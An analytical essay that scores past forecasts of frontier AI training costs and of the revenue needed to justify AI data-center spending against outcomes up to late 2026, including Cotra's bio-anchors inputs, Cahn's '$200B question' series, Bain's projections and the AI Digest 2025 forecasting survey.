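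No developer publishes the cost of its largest run, so the outcome for 2025 is a rough estimate. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, according to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. If GPT-4 was the most expensive run of 2023, and a dollar bought 1.37 times as many operations each year as the year before, GPT-4.5 cost between about $200 million and $500 million. That would make Cotra's forecast 2 to 5 times too high. A billion-dollar run has probably happened since. Anthropic spent about $21.8 billion on compute in the twelve months to September 2026, and a run that used a twentieth of that would cost more than $1 billion.

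A rival forecast came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. About 30 of the tournament's 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) forecast the cost of the largest AI experiment. Their median was $35 million by the end of 2024, doubling every 8.4 years to reach about $300 million in 2050. GPT-4.5 may already have cost that much.

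The superforecasters had two more years of information than Cotra but did worse. Many started from recent costs of about $10 million and applied a modest multiplier. Some argued that companies were cutting costs, or that spending on compute had been for status. Those who gave higher forecasts looked at company budgets and past mega-projects, or pointed out that more money would go into AI as it created more value.

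Cotra's forecast was further off on algorithmic progress than on spending. *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten review, uses John Crox's comparison of her inputs with Epoch AI's data and finds her growth rate for willingness to spend fairly close. But her model had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year when she had expected 30%.

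She had based that input mainly on a study of the compute needed to match AlexNet's 2012 score on ImageNet, then lowered it because she expected slower progress on broader abilities. According to the review, algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones where researchers have already found most of the savings. So the least accurate input was the one based on a fixed image benchmark. The figures also partly contradict Lohn and Musser, who expected algorithms to replace compute as the main source of progress. Compute contributed a factor of 3.6 to the 10.7-fold growth, and algorithms a factor of 3.0.

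### Revenue gaps

Once chatbots had customers, forecasters could work backward from the spending to the revenue it required. In *AI's $200B Question*, published in September 2023, the venture capitalist David Cahn started from the $50 billion a year that Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, was on course to earn from selling them. He doubled this to cover the other costs of a data center, chiefly energy, and doubled it again so that the company using the chips could earn a 50% margin. By this calculation, one year's chips would have to bring in $200 billion of revenue over their lifetime.

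Against that, he made assumptions he called extremely generous: Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple would each earn $10 billion a year from AI, and six other companies would each earn $5 billion. Adding the $1 billion OpenAI was earning brings the total to $71 billion, which leaves a gap of at least $125 billion.

This compares the income required over the chips' lifetime with the income from one year. If the chips last three years, $71 billion a year would just about pay for one year's purchases. A shortfall appears when purchases continue at the same rate, because each year's purchases require another $200 billion.

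In June 2024, Sequoia's *AI’s $600B Question* used the same arithmetic to get a requirement of $600 billion and a shortfall of $500 billion. Cahn, a partner at Sequoia, also wrote that the chip shortage was over, that stockpiles were growing, and that Nvidia's next chip would bring a "final surge" in demand. In July 2026, *AI’s $1.5T Question* (Cahn 2026) put the requirement for one year's spending at $1.5 trillion, and the total since ChatGPT's launch at roughly $3 trillion.

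The requirement is four times Nvidia's sales, so these figures imply that sales rose from $150 billion a year to $375 billion. That surge wasn't the last. There was no glut in 2026 either, since memory prices were soaring and Anthropic was paying extra for compute at short notice.

Cahn never gave a date on which spending would stop, so these figures don't refute the method. The gap has grown enormously in dollars, but revenue has risen as a share of the requirement. In September 2023, OpenAI's yearly revenue was 0.5% of the requirement. In July 2026, Anthropic's revenue alone, then rumored to be running at $60 billion a year, was 4% of a much larger requirement, about eight times the earlier share. Investors have to finance the dollar gap in the meantime, but the ratio is a better guide to whether customers could eventually close it. Cahn also now sees a clearer path to paying for the data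 centers, because of AI programming tools.

Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power* (2025) made a similar calculation for 2030. The consulting firm expected AI to need 200 gigawatts of capacity worldwide by then, which would take about $500 billion a year of investment in data centers. At the ratio of investment to revenue that cloud companies can sustain, that would require $2 trillion of annual revenue. Even if every company moved its own computing to the cloud and reinvested its savings from using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research, the total would still be $800 billion short.

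Bain's figure for the annual data-center spending needed on the way to 2030 is already out of date. Cahn reports that most forecasts put the largest cloud companies' data-center spending in 2026 at about $750 billion, well above that figure. By Bain's ratio, $750 billion of spending needs $3 trillion of revenue a year, while by Cahn's method it needs $1.5 trillion. The results differ because Cahn's method covers only the data center and one margin, while Bain's ratio reflects everything a cloud company has to pay for. The required revenue is therefore uncertain by a factor of two, even before demand is estimated.

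### Forecasts and outcomes

| Forecast | What it implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Carey, July 2018 | A $20 billion run by early 2023 at the latest, then the end of tenfold yearly growth | Growth slowed much earlier; the largest run by 2023 cost under $100 million |
| Benchmark error, July 2020 | Runs level off in the tens of millions of dollars | True of image classifiers; GPT-4.5 cost perhaps $200 million to $500 million |
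| Cotra, 2020 | A $1 billion run by 2025 | Probably reached a year or so late |
| Lohn and Musser, January 2022 | The trend breaks by early 2025; if not, one run costs the whole US GDP in June 2026 | The trend had already broken; Anthropic's whole compute bill was $21.8 billion in the year to September 2026 |
| XPT superforecasters, October 2022 | A $35 million run by the end of 2024 | Exceeded by 2023 |
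| Cahn, September 2023 | $200 billion of revenue needed for one year's chips | Requirement now $1.5 trillion; Anthropic's sales running at about $80 billion a year in October 2026 |
| Cahn, June 2024 | A final surge in chip demand | Implied Nvidia sales up 2.5-fold by July 2026 |
| Bain, September 2025 | $500 billion of investment a year, $2 trillion of revenue by 2030 | Investment already higher; the revenue date is still ahead |

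Every forecast that gave a figure for a single training run was off by at least a factor of two, some too high and some too low. Cotra's was the closest.

### What anyone could have known in 2020

Forecasters couldn't have calculated economic value in 2020. General models had almost no revenue, and a growth rate measured from almost nothing can be any number. Cotra had to assume that a company would see the incentive to build a transformative model, and then ask how much it could raise. The forecast depended on that assumption, which no data in 2020 could confirm.

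There is also a selection effect, because the measure that allowed for a boom looks best after AI spending boomed. Cahn points out that speculative investment in earlier technologies, including railroads, often destroyed a great deal of capital. A forecaster who had judged each of those technologies by its expected value would have predicted more spending than the returns justified. We can't tell from one boom how often such forecasts are right.

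Revenue became a usable measure around 2024. By June of that year OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $3.4 billion, up from $1.6 billion in late 2023. At that growth rate it would have been about $33 billion by the end of 2025, but the company reported just over $20 billion. This crude extrapolation was up to 60% too high, a large error over 18 months but still far better than anything available in 2020.

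### How well forecasters predicted revenue

The best record of revenue forecasts comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents (*How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, 2025). They predicted where five benchmarks and the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

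| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer desktop) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
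| Combined annualized revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

They did well on benchmarks, apart from Cybench, and their revenue forecast was about half the actual figure.

Part of the miss came from the survey itself. Its $4.7 billion starting point used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold in a year. Even threefold growth from the correct starting point gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

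The respondents were unusually optimistic about AI. AI Digest had found most of them through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this forecast about as accurately as the others. The group as a whole still underestimated what customers would pay for the technology.

Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same error. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, which she had forecast at about $17 billion. She noted that people are usually thought to make the opposite error, underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating how useful AI is.

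The survey covers one year and one revenue question, so it can't establish that forecasters generally guess too low. It does show a practical difficulty with using value as a measure, because revenue is closer than benchmark scores to what decides spending but was harder to predict. Revenue has no maximum, the companies released only occasional figures, and a starting point a few months old was already wrong by a quarter. Forecasters could anticipate benchmark scores, which have a maximum and a long public record.

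### GPT-4.5 and the smaller GPT-5

In 2025, pessimists could point to GPT-4.5 as a real disappointment. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*, but GPT-4.5 used only ten times as much. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found it worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and had seen this as a disaster.

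The extra compute used for GPT-4.5 improved its benchmark results about as much as earlier models had led people to expect. tmychow drew a trend from eight text-only Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months in 2024, so better algorithms can't explain much of the difference between them. Extending that trend by the tenfold increase in compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 puts GPT-4.5 on the trend or slightly above it. OpenAI's problem was that it could get a better product for less money elsewhere.

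GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Another hundredfold increase from GPT-4 would have taken about 10^27 operations for pre-training alone. Anyone who judged spending by the size of the largest run would have concluded that it had reached its limit.

OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. But its total spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, once the experiments are counted. Anthropic's quarterly compute expense also rose, almost fivefold between the third quarters of 2025 and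 2026.

Returns to pre-training did fall short in the sense that mattered to OpenAI, so a forecaster who assumed that value always keeps pace with scale would have been wrong about GPT-4.5. But a forecaster who fitted a curve to one kind of compute and predicted an end to spending would also have been wrong, because spending shifted to a use with better returns. The cost-limit forecasts of 2018 to 2022, like Cotra's, estimated the cost of a single training run, so they could not account for a developer that spends less on its final run and more overall.

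Moving the money works only while there is a better use for it. Ord's estimates suggested that reinforcement learning gives poor returns after the easy early gains. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, once it had learned to scale post-training productively. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but outsiders can still only estimate how much compute went into it.

### Forecasts whose dates lie ahead

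Several of the forecasts can't be judged yet.

| Forecast | Date | What will settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra: $110 billion of annualized revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | December 2026 | That month's revenue times 12 |
| Bain's *Market for AI products and services could reach up to $990 billion* (2024) | 2027 | The size of the AI market that year |
| Bain: $2 trillion of revenue needed, $800 billion of it missing | 2030 | Cloud and AI revenue against data-center investment |
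| Cotra: a $100 billion training run | 2040 | The cost of the largest run |

The first may turn out too low, even though Cotra made it after her miss on 2025. Anthropic's sales were running at about $80 billion a year in October 2026. OpenAI had reached $20 billion at the end of 2025, so the total is about $100 billion even if OpenAI hasn't grown since. Her 80th percentile was $300 billion, so the outcome will probably still fall inside her range. The 2026 edition of the AI Digest survey, announced in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, also has a revenue question, which will give a second year of results.

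Bain's 2030 figure is the most important of these for a cost-limit forecast, and the hardest to score. Bain estimates that $2 trillion of revenue would sustain $500 billion of investment. If investment falls to match a smaller revenue, the gap closes and the prediction of a limit comes true. If investors keep covering the gap, as they have since 2023, a shortfall in 2030 won't show when they will stop. To make the result checkable, a forecaster would need to state now what levels of revenue and investment would count as a failure.

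The deadline for earning Cahn's $200 billion is also close, because the chips that Nvidia sold in 2023 are reaching the end of the usual three-year life. But companies report revenue by product, not by the age of the chips that produced it. Anthropic's 2026 revenue came from several generations of machines, so crediting all of it to the oldest would make the 2023 spending look much better than it was.
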